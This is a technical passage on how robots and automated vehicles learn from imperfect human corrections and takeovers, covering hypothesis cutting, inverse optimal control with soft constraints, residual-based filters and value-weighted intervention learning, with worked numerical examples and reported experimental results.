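Directional corrections allow a more drastic approach, in which each correction permanently eliminates part of the hypothesis space. Under Jin and colleagues' condition, described earlier, a correction must point downhill on the person's cost. If that cost is a weighted sum of features, the condition is a linear inequality in the weights, so it divides the hypothesis space with a flat cut and keeps one side. Because the robot's plan minimises the cost under its current guess, the cost under that guess is flat in every direction around the plan, so the cut passes through the guess. If the robot always guesses near the middle of the remaining hypotheses, each correction removes roughly half of them. Ten corrections then leave about a thousandth of the original space, and 20 leave about a millionth.

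The drawback of this speed is that a single wrong correction can permanently eliminate the true value. Suppose the hypothesis space is a single weight between 0 and 1, and the true value is 0.3. The robot guesses 0.5, and the person correctly signals "lower", which leaves 0 to 0.5. The robot then guesses 0.25. The person means "higher" but signals "lower" by mistake, which leaves 0 to 0.25. The person signals "higher" every time after that, and the guesses approach 0.25 but never pass it. If the mistake had come at the first guess, the robot would have ended up at 0.5 instead, four times as far from the true value.

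Such mistakes can cause trouble even when they are rare. If 5% of corrections are wrong and the errors are independent, there is only a 36% chance that the first 20 are all right. A correction that contradicts the person's true objective permanently removes that objective from the model. Not every wrong correction does this, since the person may have chosen the worse of two directions that both help.

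Safe MPC Alignment uses these cuts to learn a safety constraint instead of a cost, and it can report that no hypothesis fits. In the one-weight example, the remaining range never becomes empty, because each cut passes through a guess inside it. The sign that no hypothesis fits is that the range has shrunk to almost nothing while the person is still correcting the robot. A designer who knows how much each cut removes can calculate in advance how many corrections it should take to shrink the range that far.

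The declaration stops the robot from acting on a constraint that plainly doesn't satisfy the person, but it doesn't identify the cause. The constraint may be missing from the hypothesis space, as with the cup and the person's body, or the person may have signalled "left" once when they meant "right". Before adding new features, the developer should replay the corrections, leaving out one at a time. If some hypothesis fits all the others once a single correction is removed, the developer should check that correction.

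### Letting hypotheses survive a few wrong answers

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also cut hypotheses, but they make each cut depend on a vote. Their method learns from preference labels on pairs of movements rather than from pushes. It collects the labels in batches and counts how many in a batch each hypothesis agrees with. If the method allows no errors, a hypothesis must agree with every label to be kept, and Xie and colleagues prove that a single false label then permanently removes the true reward.

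The remedy is to assume that up to a fraction γ of the labels in each batch may be wrong. With ten labels and γ = 0.3, the method keeps every hypothesis that agrees with at least seven labels. If no more than three labels are wrong, the true reward disagrees with at most those three, so the method keeps it without having to identify the wrong labels.

Counting votes also works when the hypotheses don't form a simple geometric shape. The earlier cutting methods need rewards or constraints that are weighted sums of features. Here the reward can be a neural network, because the program only has to test sampled networks against the labels. The program also chooses which pairs of movements to show people. It picks pairs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, so under the strict rule either answer eliminates some of them. A likely drawback is that the hypotheses may disagree most about movements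 that people also find hard to compare.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with model predictive control on standard simulated control tasks, walking robots and a robot hand that turns objects. They report that it matched or beat leading methods when all the labels were correct, and did significantly better than them when a high percentage were wrong.

The tolerance makes each batch less informative. A hypothesis that agrees with labels only by chance matches all ten about 0.1% of the time, but matches at least seven 17% of the time. It takes roughly four tolerant batches, or 40 labels, to eliminate as many of these hypotheses as one strict batch of ten.

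### Choosing the assumed error share

The next table covers ten batches of ten labels, with 20% of labels wrong at random. It uses the worst-case assumption that the true reward is lost whenever a batch contains more wrong labels than the method allows.

| Wrong labels allowed per batch | Chance that the true reward survives all ten batches | Chance that a random hypothesis survives one batch |
|---|---|---|
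| 0 | Almost 0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% |
| 4 | 72% | 38% |
| 5 | 94% | 62% |

Allowing two wrong labels in ten matches the true noise rate exactly, but it almost always eliminates the true reward because some batches will contain four or five errors by chance. Allowing three still eliminates it more often than not. The allowance has to cover the batch with the most errors. Once the true reward is eliminated, more data can't restore it, and the robot settles on whichever wrong hypothesis fits the remaining labels.

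If the assumed share of errors is too high, the robot keeps the true reward but learns slowly. With five errors allowed, a random hypothesis survives most batches, and two hypotheses that give opposite answers to every question can both survive if the labels split evenly between them. The person then has to answer many more questions, and may tire and make more mistakes.

Larger batches ease this trade-off because the share of wrong labels varies less from batch to batch. If the same 100 labels form a single batch and the method allows 30 errors, it keeps the true reward about 99% of the time instead of 28%. But the program then has to choose all 100 questions before it learns from any answers, so more of those questions will be uninformative.

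No batch size protects against a consistent bias in the labels. Suppose people wrongly favour the cautious movement in four of every ten pairs. A hypothesis with the same bias matches all ten labels, while the true reward matches only six and fails the vote at γ = 0.3. Raising the allowance to four disagreements in ten keeps the true reward, but it also keeps the biased hypothesis, which still scores higher.

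A developer could apply the same vote to directional corrections by keeping the hypotheses that fit at least seven of ten pushes. Pushes that closely follow one another should share a single vote. To decide how many wrong pushes to tolerate, the developer can count the wrong directions in each group of ten during staged runs like those described earlier, where the right correction is known. The limit should be somewhat higher than the count in the worst groups, because people are likely to make more mistakes in a busy kitchen than in a test.

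## Using inverse control and soft constraints to judge corrections

A developer who can write down a machine's goal and limits can judge a single correction by comparing it with what a good controller would have done. Inverse control uses the same equations to try to estimate any unknown parts of the goal or limits from people's behaviour.

### What an optimal action looks like

Suppose an automated shuttle bus minimises the cost (v − 10)², where v is its speed in metres per second. It would ideally travel at 10 m/s, but the road has a limit of 8 m/s, so the best it can do is 8. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe such solutions in general. For a cost c and a limit written as g(v) ≤ 0, they are

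$$\nabla c(v) + \lambda \nabla g(v) = 0, \qquad g(v) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(v) = 0$$

The multiplier λ acts like a force that stops the cost from pulling the bus past the limit. The equation on the left means the two forces balance. The one on the right means the limit exerts a force only when the bus is traveling at exactly that speed. For the bus, g is v − 8, so the balance equation is 2(v − 10) + λ = 0, and λ is 4 at 8 m/s. If the limit were 12 m/s, the bus would travel at 10 m/s and λ would be 0. A controller that plans many actions has a balance equation for each one, with extra terms for how the machine moves.

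Inverse control starts with the actions and solves for the unknowns. Suppose a driver travels at 10 m/s where the limit is 12, and at 8 m/s where the limit is 8. The developer assumes a cost of (v − s)², where v is the driver's speed and s is the unknown preferred speed. On the faster road the driver is below the limit, so the limit's multiplier λ is 0 and s must be 10. On the slower road λ is 4, so the limit was holding the driver back.

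### How noise hides a limit

Now suppose the driver's recorded speed on the slower road is 7.9 m/s. The condition λ × (7.9 − 8) = 0 forces λ to be 0, as if the limit weren't there. No single preferred speed then fits both 10 and 7.9 m/s exactly, so the standard method chooses the one that minimizes the squared error in the balance equations. The result is 8.95 m/s, and a bus that learned this value would drive too slowly on every open road.

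A recorded speed of 8.1 causes the same problem, because λ × 0.1 = 0 also forces λ to be 0. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a noisy action has zero probability of lying exactly on a limit. The standard method, applied literally, therefore ignores every limit. A simple fix, truncation, treats any reading beyond the limit as exactly on it. This corrects the 8.1 reading but not the 7.9, and about half of all readings fall below the limit if the noise is symmetric.

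More data doesn't necessarily help, even when the noise is random and averages to zero. Suppose there is no speed limit, and a driver balances speed against energy use with the cost (v − 10)² + θv². If θ is 0.25, the best speed is 8 m/s. If the recorded speeds scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, least squares gives

$$\theta = \frac{10 \times 8}{8^2 + 1^2} - 1 \approx 0.23$$

however many recordings the developer collects. The noise gets squared in the calculation, and squares don't cancel out. With a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the estimate settles at 0.18, which implies a best speed of 8.5.

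Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023) avoid it in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* by estimating the optimal actions and the cost weights together. They prove that the estimates from one version of their method approach the true weights as demonstrations accumulate, if the machine's dynamics are linear, the noise averages to zero and the solver finds the best solution. They also assume that all demonstrations scatter around one optimal sequence of actions. If half the drivers aim for 6 m/s and half for 8, the method will estimate an optimum near 7.

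Another approach is to compare how well the data fit with and without the limit. In the example with two roads, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the limit was holding the driver back, the speed of 7.9 is off by only half a standard deviation. If it wasn't, the preferred speed of 8.95 is more than five standard deviations from both readings, so the limit was almost certainly in force. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, use this reasoning to decide which of many limits were in force, skipping combinations that can't fit better than the best explanation found so far.

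The experiments compared two versions of the likelihood method with standard least squares on two simulated systems, with 1,000 trials at each combination of noise levels. The error in the resulting actions grew fastest with least squares. The better likelihood version took about 3 seconds on the linear system, compared with 0.15 seconds for least squares. That is fast enough to check a log overnight but too slow to judge a push as it happens.

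### A penalty that fades in with the noise

Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger remove the on-off decision by turning the limit into part of the cost:

$$\min_v \; (v-10)^2 + \rho\,\max(0,\, v-8)$$

The bus now incurs a penalty of ρ for each metre per second above the limit. If ρ is 3, the best speed is 8.5, because the benefit of going slightly over the limit outweighs the penalty. If ρ is 4 or more, the best speed is 8. Engineers call this an exact penalty because a large enough weight gives the same answer as a strict limit. The weight must be at least the multiplier λ, which is 4 here.

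The slope of this penalty still jumps from 0 to ρ at the limit, so small errors in v still matter. The remedy is to average the penalty over the noise:

$$\Psi(\mu,\sigma) = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

μ is how far the average action lies beyond the limit, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The slope of Ψ is Φ(μ/σ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.2, the slope is 0.02 at 7.6 m/s, 0.16 at 7.8, 0.50 at 8 and 0.84 at 8.2.

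In the example with two roads, the slope at 7.9 m/s is 0.31, so the limit still has an effect. A weight of about 13.6 balances the equation at that speed, and the preferred speed stays at 10 m/s. The size of the noise determines how gradually the penalty sets in, so the developer doesn't have to choose this. They do need to know the size of the noise, which they could measure from the spread of people's corrections in staged runs.

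The penalty method also has fewer unknowns because it shares its weights across demonstrations. With ten demonstrations of ten steps and one limit, it estimates ten weights, while the standard method estimates 100 multipliers, one for each step of each demonstration.

### Tests on three simulated systems

The researchers tested the method on a mass attached to a spring, a pendulum and a bicycle model (a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel). Each system had one known limit, such as the maximum torque on the pendulum or how quickly the car's steering angle could change. They ran ten repeats at each noise level, with ten noisy demonstrations per repeat. The entries below are average errors in the estimated cost weights, whose true values lay between 3 and 10. Noise is given as a percentage of the average control input.

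| System | Noise | Standard method | Truncation | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Bicycle model | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Bicycle model | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

With almost no noise (0.01%), all three methods were nearly exact, presumably because the software treats an action very close to the limit as being on it. At 5% noise, the standard method's error on the bicycle model was 37 times the largest true weight. On the pendulum, its error was 8.60 in every run. The true weights were 10, 5 and 7, and √(5² + 7²) is 8.60, so the method was probably setting the weights of 5 and 7 to zero.

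Truncation did slightly better than smoothing on the mass and spring, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeats. Truncation barely helped on the pendulum, where noise had probably moved many actions below the limit.

The smoothed penalty also worked best when the model of the machine was wrong. When the assumed length of the car was off by up to 5%, its error at 5% noise was 0.61, compared with 370.99 and 9.73 for the other two methods. The test conditions were still far from those of use on people, since the limits were known and linear and the noise averaged to zero. The tests also measured errors in weights, which don't translate directly into errors in driving.

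### Scoring a correction

The same equation could serve as a filter if the developer already has a trusted cost and limit. The following calculation only illustrates the idea, because Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger estimate costs from noisy demonstrations and do not filter feedback from biased people.

Suppose a safety operator on the shuttle bus can correct its speed with a pedal. The limit is 8 m/s, the noise in the operator's corrections is 0.2 m/s and the penalty weight is 8. A weight of 8 makes 8 m/s the balance point, since the slope Φ is one half there and 8 × 0.5 equals the multiplier of 4. For a corrected speed v, the amount left over in the balance equation is the residual

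$$R(v) = 2(v-10) + 8\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{v-8}{0.2}\right)$$

| Speed after the correction | Pull of the goal | Push of the limit | Residual | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s | −10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 | Over-conservative |
| 7.8 m/s | −4.4 | 1.3 | −3.1 | Within ordinary noise |
| 8.0 m/s | −4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | Optimal |
| 8.2 m/s | −3.6 | 6.7 | 3.1 | Within ordinary noise |
| 9.2 m/s | −1.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | Over-aggressive |

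The residual is positive when slowing down would improve the balance and negative when speeding up would. Speeds three standard deviations from the limit, 7.4 and 8.6 m/s, have residuals of −5.2 and 5.2, respectively. A filter that flags residuals outside this range would catch the corrections to 5 and 9.2 m/s and rarely flag an operator who was aiming for 8 m/s.

The residual is a slope, so it doesn't measure how much harm a correction does. A speed six standard deviations above the limit has only about twice the residual of a speed one standard deviation above it. The extra cost compared with driving at 8 m/s is more useful for down-weighting. With the unsmoothed penalty, this extra cost is 21 for a correction to 5 m/s, 6.2 for one to 9.2 m/s, and 2.8 for one to either 7.4 or 8.6 m/s.

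These costs reflect how the developer chose to balance speeding against delay. Someone who considers speeding worse than delay could raise the penalty weight to 16, but the residual would then be zero at 7.87 m/s instead of 8, so the filter would favour driving slightly below the limit.

The filter should also compare the speeds before and after the correction. If the bus is travelling at 5 m/s and the operator raises its speed to 7 m/s, the residual goes from −10 to −6. The new speed still looks over-conservative, but it is a clear improvement. A robot could learn from the direction of the correction without treating 7 m/s as the target.

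For a single speed, a developer could measure the distance from 8 and get the same ranking. The residual is more useful for a robot arm with several joints and limits, because checking the balance equations takes much less computation than solving the whole control problem again to find the best action. But the method needs an explicit cost function. For many driver takeovers nobody can write one down, so a learned estimate of value has to replace it.

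No published study appears to reject human corrections in this way, although one may exist. The closest example seems to be *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023), which infers unknown limits by minimizing the KKT residual. As expected, the residual was lower for optimal demonstrations than for suboptimal ones, which supports using it as a score, but the paper did not use it to discard demonstrations. In its simulated robot-arm task, the demonstrations were suboptimal because the robot moved differently from its model, not because a person had misjudged something. It is therefore unclear how well the residual separates bad human corrections from good ones.

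### Limits with a price and limits on average

Engineers use "soft constraint" to mean either a limit that a machine may break with a penalty, like the speed limit with a penalty weight of 3, or a limit that needs to hold only on average. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses the second meaning. Its example is a rule not to use more than 3 units of energy. A strict limit would apply to every trip, but an average limit allows some trips to use more if others use less.

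The type of limit affects which trips a filter should discard. Suppose the limit is 3 units and three trips use 1, 2 and 6 units. Under a strict limit, the 6-unit trip is a violation. Under a soft limit with a penalty of 2 per excess unit, that trip incurs a penalty of 6, which arriving on time may justify. Under an average limit, all three trips are acceptable together because their average is exactly 3. If a filter then discards the 1-unit trip as over-conservative, the average rises to 4, which exceeds the limit.

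An average limit therefore can't identify a single bad correction. It is also a poor way to prevent accidents. If a robot passes nine people at a distance of 1 metre and hits the tenth, its average clearance is still 0.9 metres. Average limits make more sense for energy, wear or noise, where a good trip can offset a bad one.

Gaurav and colleagues chose soft constraints because a strict limit is often impossible to guarantee when events are partly random, and because expert data may contain sensor noise and occasional violations. Their method trains a controller to earn as much of a known reward as the current limit allows, then changes the limit to penalise that controller's behaviour while keeping the experts' behaviour acceptable on average, and repeats. In four simulated tasks with a known true limit, the mean squared error of the learned limit was 0.02–0.08, compared with 0.11–0.25 for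 the better of two rival methods.

A soft constraint, which penalises violations rather than forbidding them, is useful when two limits conflict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of the bus while it is travelling at 8 m/s. Stopping in time requires decelerating at 6.4 m/s², but the comfort limit is 4 m/s². If the filter treats comfort as a strict limit, it will discard the emergency stop, which may be the most valuable correction in the log.

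*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) argues against discarding such data, because automated cars will also meet pedestrians who step into the road. Its method keeps the data and ranks the limits instead. The test used a toy car with limits on acceleration and distance from pedestrians. When the limits had equal rank, the trained car broke both, though less than the expert had. The expert was a control program with added noise, so the result doesn't show how the method handles human misjudgments.

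### Learning the limit from the same people

So far, the filter has relied on a supplied limit of 8 m/s, but inverse control can also estimate the limit. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) learns the cost and the limits together. The method computes the convex hull of all the observed states and actions and treats each face as a candidate limit. It then solves the KKT conditions and keeps the candidates with large multipliers, because those limits help explain the behaviour.

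In their pendulum example, the motor could apply at most 5 newton-metres. Early in the movement, the torque reached 5 and the multiplier was positive, so the method identified the limit. Later the torque stayed below 5. The highest observed torque was still a candidate limit, but its multiplier was zero, so the method correctly rejected it. Menner and colleagues also applied the method to three people who each held one end of an object while a robot moved it. They predicted individual movements with low error by including limits on the shoulder.

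A limit inferred from people's behaviour can't show that they could safely have gone further. Suppose the shuttle bus could safely travel at 8 m/s, but every operator slows it to about 6, so the candidate limit is 6. If the cost is still (v − 10)², the multiplier is 8 at that limit, compared with 4 at the true one. The operators' excessive caution therefore makes the false limit look more important.

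A filter built on this limit will approve the caution that produced it. With a limit of 6 m/s, a penalty weight of 16 puts the balance point at 6, and the residuals change as follows:

| Speed after the correction | Residual with the true limit of 8 | Residual with the fitted limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 6.0 m/s | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| 8.0 m/s | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| 9.2 m/s | 6.4 | 14.4 |

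The filter now accepts the over-conservative corrections and rejects the one operator who drives at the right speed. If everyone had driven at 9 m/s instead, the fitted limit would be too loose and 8 m/s would look too cautious. Smoothing doesn't help in either case because it corrects for scatter around the right action, and these operators' actions are centered on the wrong one. Checking whether any hypothesis fits, as Xie and colleagues do, wouldn't help either, because a limit of 6 m/s fits the operators perfectly.

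Gaurav and colleagues recognise this problem. They expect that if the experts' behaviour is suboptimal, their method will learn different limits that make that behaviour look optimal. In their test on recorded highway traffic, where the true limit is unknown, they judged a learned limit partly by whether it permitted the speeds and gaps that drivers had used. By that standard, if most drivers follow too closely, a good method will learn that following closely is acceptable. *DRIVE* (2025), which also learns soft constraints from recorded traffic, would have the same difficulty if it were used to find bad driving.

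The data often can't even show whether people are obeying a limit or following a preference. Operators who drive at 6 m/s may believe that the road is dangerous above that speed, or they may just like driving at it. Both explanations fit the data, but they imply different behaviour on a road that everyone agrees is safe. Gaurav and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is known and learn only the limit. The distinction matters less for a personalised car, where the goal is to reproduce the driver's habits. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes using inverse control to fit an MPC controller's weights to a driver's own data.

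Choosing where to collect demonstrations doesn't remove the problem either, because operators who are too cautious everywhere will also be too cautious in the chosen places. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that requests demonstrations where they would reveal the most about an unknown limit. This can reduce the number needed, but it builds on methods that assume the demonstrations are close to optimal.

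*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that learning from safe experts, even perfect ones, recovers the states from which failure has become unavoidable, not just the failures a developer may expect. A bus that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s, so if it is 5 metres from a wall at that speed, it can't avoid a crash. A safe expert avoids that state, so the learned constraint includes it. A bus that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 4 metres, so the same state is safe for it. A filter that reused the first bus's constraint for the second would wrongly flag sound corrections as over-aggressive.

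### Finding an outside reference

The developer needs at least one reference that doesn't come from the people under review, and this can be an upper speed limit calculated from physics. If the bus can see 8 metres ahead and brake at 4 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2 × 4 × 8) = 8 m/s, ignoring reaction time. If a wet road reduces its braking to 2 m/s², the limit falls to 5.7 m/s. A correction to 5.7 has a residual of −8.6 under the dry-road limit, although it is exactly right in the rain. The developer therefore has to record the conditions with each correction and recalculate the limit for those conditions.

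*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) trains an imitating controller with a safety filter, which changes each action the controller proposes as little as possible to satisfy known limits. The controller learns from the changed action as well as from the expert. In the shuttle example, such a filter would lower 9.2 m/s to 8 m/s but leave 5 m/s alone, because driving slowly doesn't break a speed limit.

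To detect over-conservative corrections, the developer needs a second reference for how much progress the machine must make. If the timetable allows 90 seconds for a 600-metre stretch, the bus has to average at least 6.7 m/s. Operators who hold it at 6 m/s in dry weather will miss the timetable, even if they all agree with one another. If the bus can't meet the timetable in the rain, the developer should change the timetable and keep the cautious corrections.

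## Filtering human takeovers during robot and vehicle training

A test driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a parked van. She steers too far the other way, brakes more than she needs to, straightens up and hands control back. Her takeover is good evidence that she disliked where the car was heading, but much weaker evidence that her own driving was worth copying. A car trained to copy everything she did will learn the overcorrection and the needless braking too.

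Several recent methods learn from experience how well each situation tends to turn out, and use that estimate to decide how much to trust the person's actions. This means they don't need an explicit cost function, which the residual test for the shuttle bus does.

### Early, late and clumsy takeovers

A machine can learn from a human takeover by copying what the person did or by avoiding what it was doing just before. The person's poor timing or lack of skill affects these two methods differently.

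| Takeover | Effect of copying the person | Effect of avoiding the machine's last actions |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The machine learns a manoeuvre it didn't need | It learns to avoid a sound plan |
| Too late | It learns emergency recoveries, and to start them late | It may avoid the wrong action, because the mistake came earlier |
| Well timed but clumsy | It learns to hesitate and overshoot | It learns the right lesson |

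Suppose a robot tilts a plug while lifting it, and the supervisor steps in four seconds later, when the plug jams in the socket. If the robot penalises only its last action, it learns not to push, even though the mistake was the tilt.

People are also inconsistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 33 actions for a robot that acts ten times a second. Some of this spread may come from the repetition, since the operators knew what was coming after the first viewing.

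### Expert Intervention Learning

HG-DAgger (2019) let a person take over whenever they liked and trained the robot to copy their actions. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also used the time when the person did nothing. If an expert is watching and leaves the controls alone, the robot's behaviour is presumably good enough. A takeover means the robot has got into a bad situation, and the expert's actions show a way out.

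Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, turns these observations into constraints on Q(s, a), an estimate of how well things will go if the robot takes action a in state s. In simplified form, with B as the level that counts as good enough, they are

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) &\ge B && \text{while the expert leaves the robot alone} \\ Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) &< B && \text{just before a takeover} \\ Q(s, a_{\text{expert}}) &\ge Q(s, a) && \text{for every other action, during a takeover} \end{aligned}$$

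The robot only needs to stay above B, not find the best action everywhere. In real and simulated driving tests, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth.

The constraint on the bottom line assumes that the expert drives nearly perfectly during a takeover. The constraint on the top line assumes that the expert would have stepped in if anything were wrong, so an expert who looks away during a near miss unintentionally marks it as good enough.

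### Checking whether the person's actions helped

A filter can drop the assumption of near-perfect driving and check whether the situation improved. Let V(s) be the total reward to expect from state s onward. The advantage of a stretch of H steps is

$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} r_i + V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the robot is 100 steps from finishing, so V is −100. A person takes over for 16 steps.

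| What the person does | V afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Moves straight towards the goal | −75 | −16 − 75 + 100 = 9 |
| Makes ordinary progress | −84 | −16 − 84 + 100 = 0 |
| Pulls the hand back and hesitates | −110 | −16 − 110 + 100 = −26 |

A filter with a threshold of zero would keep only the top row. It compares the person's behaviour with typical behaviour from the same state, and typical behaviour may be better or worse than what this robot would do now.

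Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, compare the person directly with the robot. They weight each human action by

$$\beta = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})\big)$$

where σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula and the robot's action comes from its latest controller, not the one the person overrode. As the robot improves, the person's old actions lose weight. They never lose all of it, though. A success earns 1 point and everything else 0, so if the estimates stay in that range, β lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

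A robot arm trained this way pressed a bell in 100% of its final tests, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. With a fixed weight of 0.5, success on the bell task was 76%. In another test, the operators moved the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal, much like the protective withdrawals described at the start. Success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, a method that relies more on imitation.

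### ROVE: takeovers on a humanoid robot

Clumsy takeovers are especially common on robots that are hard to operate. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, uses a humanoid robot with jointed hands. The robot's controller is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, and an operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion capture takes over its body and hands. The operator must first match the robot's posture and can't feel what its hands touch. Even skilled operators often pull a hand back or hesitate before making progress.

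The method therefore divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage that begins once the operator makes sustained progress. It deducts 1 point for each step, 500 points when the robot's attempt fails, and another 500 when the adaptation stage ends.

The position of that second penalty determines whether the operator's early fumbling gets a low value. Suppose adaptation takes 50 steps and recovery takes 200. With the penalty at the end of adaptation, the value is about −750 when the operator takes over and −200 when recovery begins, so both the near failure and the fumbling get low values. If the penalty came at takeover, the first fumbling states would be worth about −250, almost as much as the start of recovery.

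*ROVE* also estimates values optimistically. Suppose half the episodes that pass through a state finish with a total of −100 and half with −600. The average is −350. *ROVE* gives 70% of the weight to errors on the high side, which in this example gives

$$0.7 \times (-100) + 0.3 \times (-600) = -250$$

An action that leads to an expected total of −300 is above the average but below the optimistic estimate. Using the optimistic estimate therefore raises the standard for human actions in data that contain many failures. The value function also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the job with their own hands, half of which show failures. It can use these videos because it scores camera images rather than robot movements.

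Next, the program calculates the advantage of every 16-step stretch and labels the top 30% as positive and the rest as negative. The controller trains on every stretch and its label, including the negative ones. At run time, the program pushes the controller's movements towards those it associates with the positive label and away from those it associates with the negative one. A positive label means only that a stretch ranked in the top 30% of the dataset. If 50% of the stretches were good, 20% of all stretches would be wrongly labeled negative.

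The researchers compared *ROVE* with three other ways of using takeovers on the same robot:

| Method | Treatment of the person's actions |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies all of them |
| RECAP | Treats everything after adaptation as good |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Deletes stretches with a low advantage and copies the rest |
| *ROVE* | Labels every stretch and learns from good and bad ones |

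HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a controller trained only on the original demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated as the operators had. *ROVE* had the best average success rate. Its comparison with filtered behaviour cloning is the most useful for filter design because both used the same value function. *ROVE*'s higher success rate suggests that bad stretches are worth keeping if they are marked as bad in training. This fits Gong and colleagues' result that deleting pairs with an unsafe winner made a controller worse.

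Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, *ROVE* raised success at erasing a whiteboard from 45% to 80% (9 to 16 of 20 trials) and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7% to 86.7% (17 to 26 of 30). Each round also added 69–104 episodes, so the gains did not come from the filter alone. More demonstrations improved ordinary training too, although robots trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from their own failures.

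Another test moved the penalty to the start of the takeover. Success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, with a 50-step horizon in both cases. The drop is in the expected direction, but it amounts to only three trials in 20 and could easily be chance. The paper recommends placing the boundary late when in doubt. A late boundary loses a few good recovery steps, while an early one includes fumbling that the optimistic estimate may then amplify.

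### GAINS: coping with inconsistent timing

Some methods ignore what the person did and learn only from the fact that they stepped in. RLIF, for example, penalises the robot for behaviour that leads to a takeover and treats each takeover as an exact signal. But people step in at different moments, so the same action in the same state may be penalised in one run but not in another.

GAINS gives 10 points for success and subtracts 1 for the action just before a takeover. For each action, it learns a distribution of total points rather than a single expected total. Two networks each describe this distribution with 25 values, ordered from worst to best. During training, it discards the highest estimates because they are often too optimistic. To choose an action, it samples several candidates and picks the one with the highest average over the lower part of its distribution.

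Suppose one action has an even chance of succeeding at once, worth 10, or triggering a takeover, worth −1, for an average of 4.5. Another action always succeeds but takes 30 steps longer. GAINS discounts future rewards by 3% per step, so the later success is worth 4.0 now. An ordinary learner would choose the risky action because its average is higher. GAINS chooses the slower one because it compares the worse half of each action's outcomes, which are worth −1 and 4.0.

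GAINS keeps every takeover and doesn't estimate how late each one was, so it is not a filter. It also probably handles over-conservative feedback poorly. A nervous supervisor who steps in too early adds penalties to the lower part of the distribution for sound actions, which is the part GAINS relies on most.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with three training runs each. On the box-arranging task, it reached 94% success, and they reported a 44% lead over RLIF. Choosing actions without the pessimistic rule lowered success by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. On two easier tasks, AWAC, which copies the actions it estimates to be better, did just as well and learned faster, probably because the help was reliable.

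In the simulations, people decided when to step in, but trained programs supplied the actions. The programs for the box task and a rope-straightening task were trained with GAINS, and these were the two tasks on which GAINS clearly outperformed the other methods. Every method received the same help, but the actions may have suited GAINS best. The tests also never varied how inconsistent the timing was, so they can't show how much of the gain came from handling that inconsistency.

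On two real robots, people decided when to take over and what actions to take. With GAINS, the success rate over the latest ten training episodes passed 90% within 35–60 minutes of training, both for picking up a spoon and for inserting a USB plug. RLIF did badly on the USB task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to late or inaccurate takeovers, because the robot blocked the operator's view of the plug.

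### When a poor value estimate rejects good help

Filtering by value can prevent the robot from correcting the poor estimates that the filter relies on. Early in training, the robot has rarely finished the task, so it has little evidence that any route leads to success. Suppose a person lines up a plug with its socket. The true value of that position is 0.8, but the robot estimates 0.1 because it has never finished the task from there. It estimates 0.2 for the position that its own clumsy action would reach. The filter therefore rejects the person's action, the robot gets less practice on the better route, and its estimate for that route stays low.

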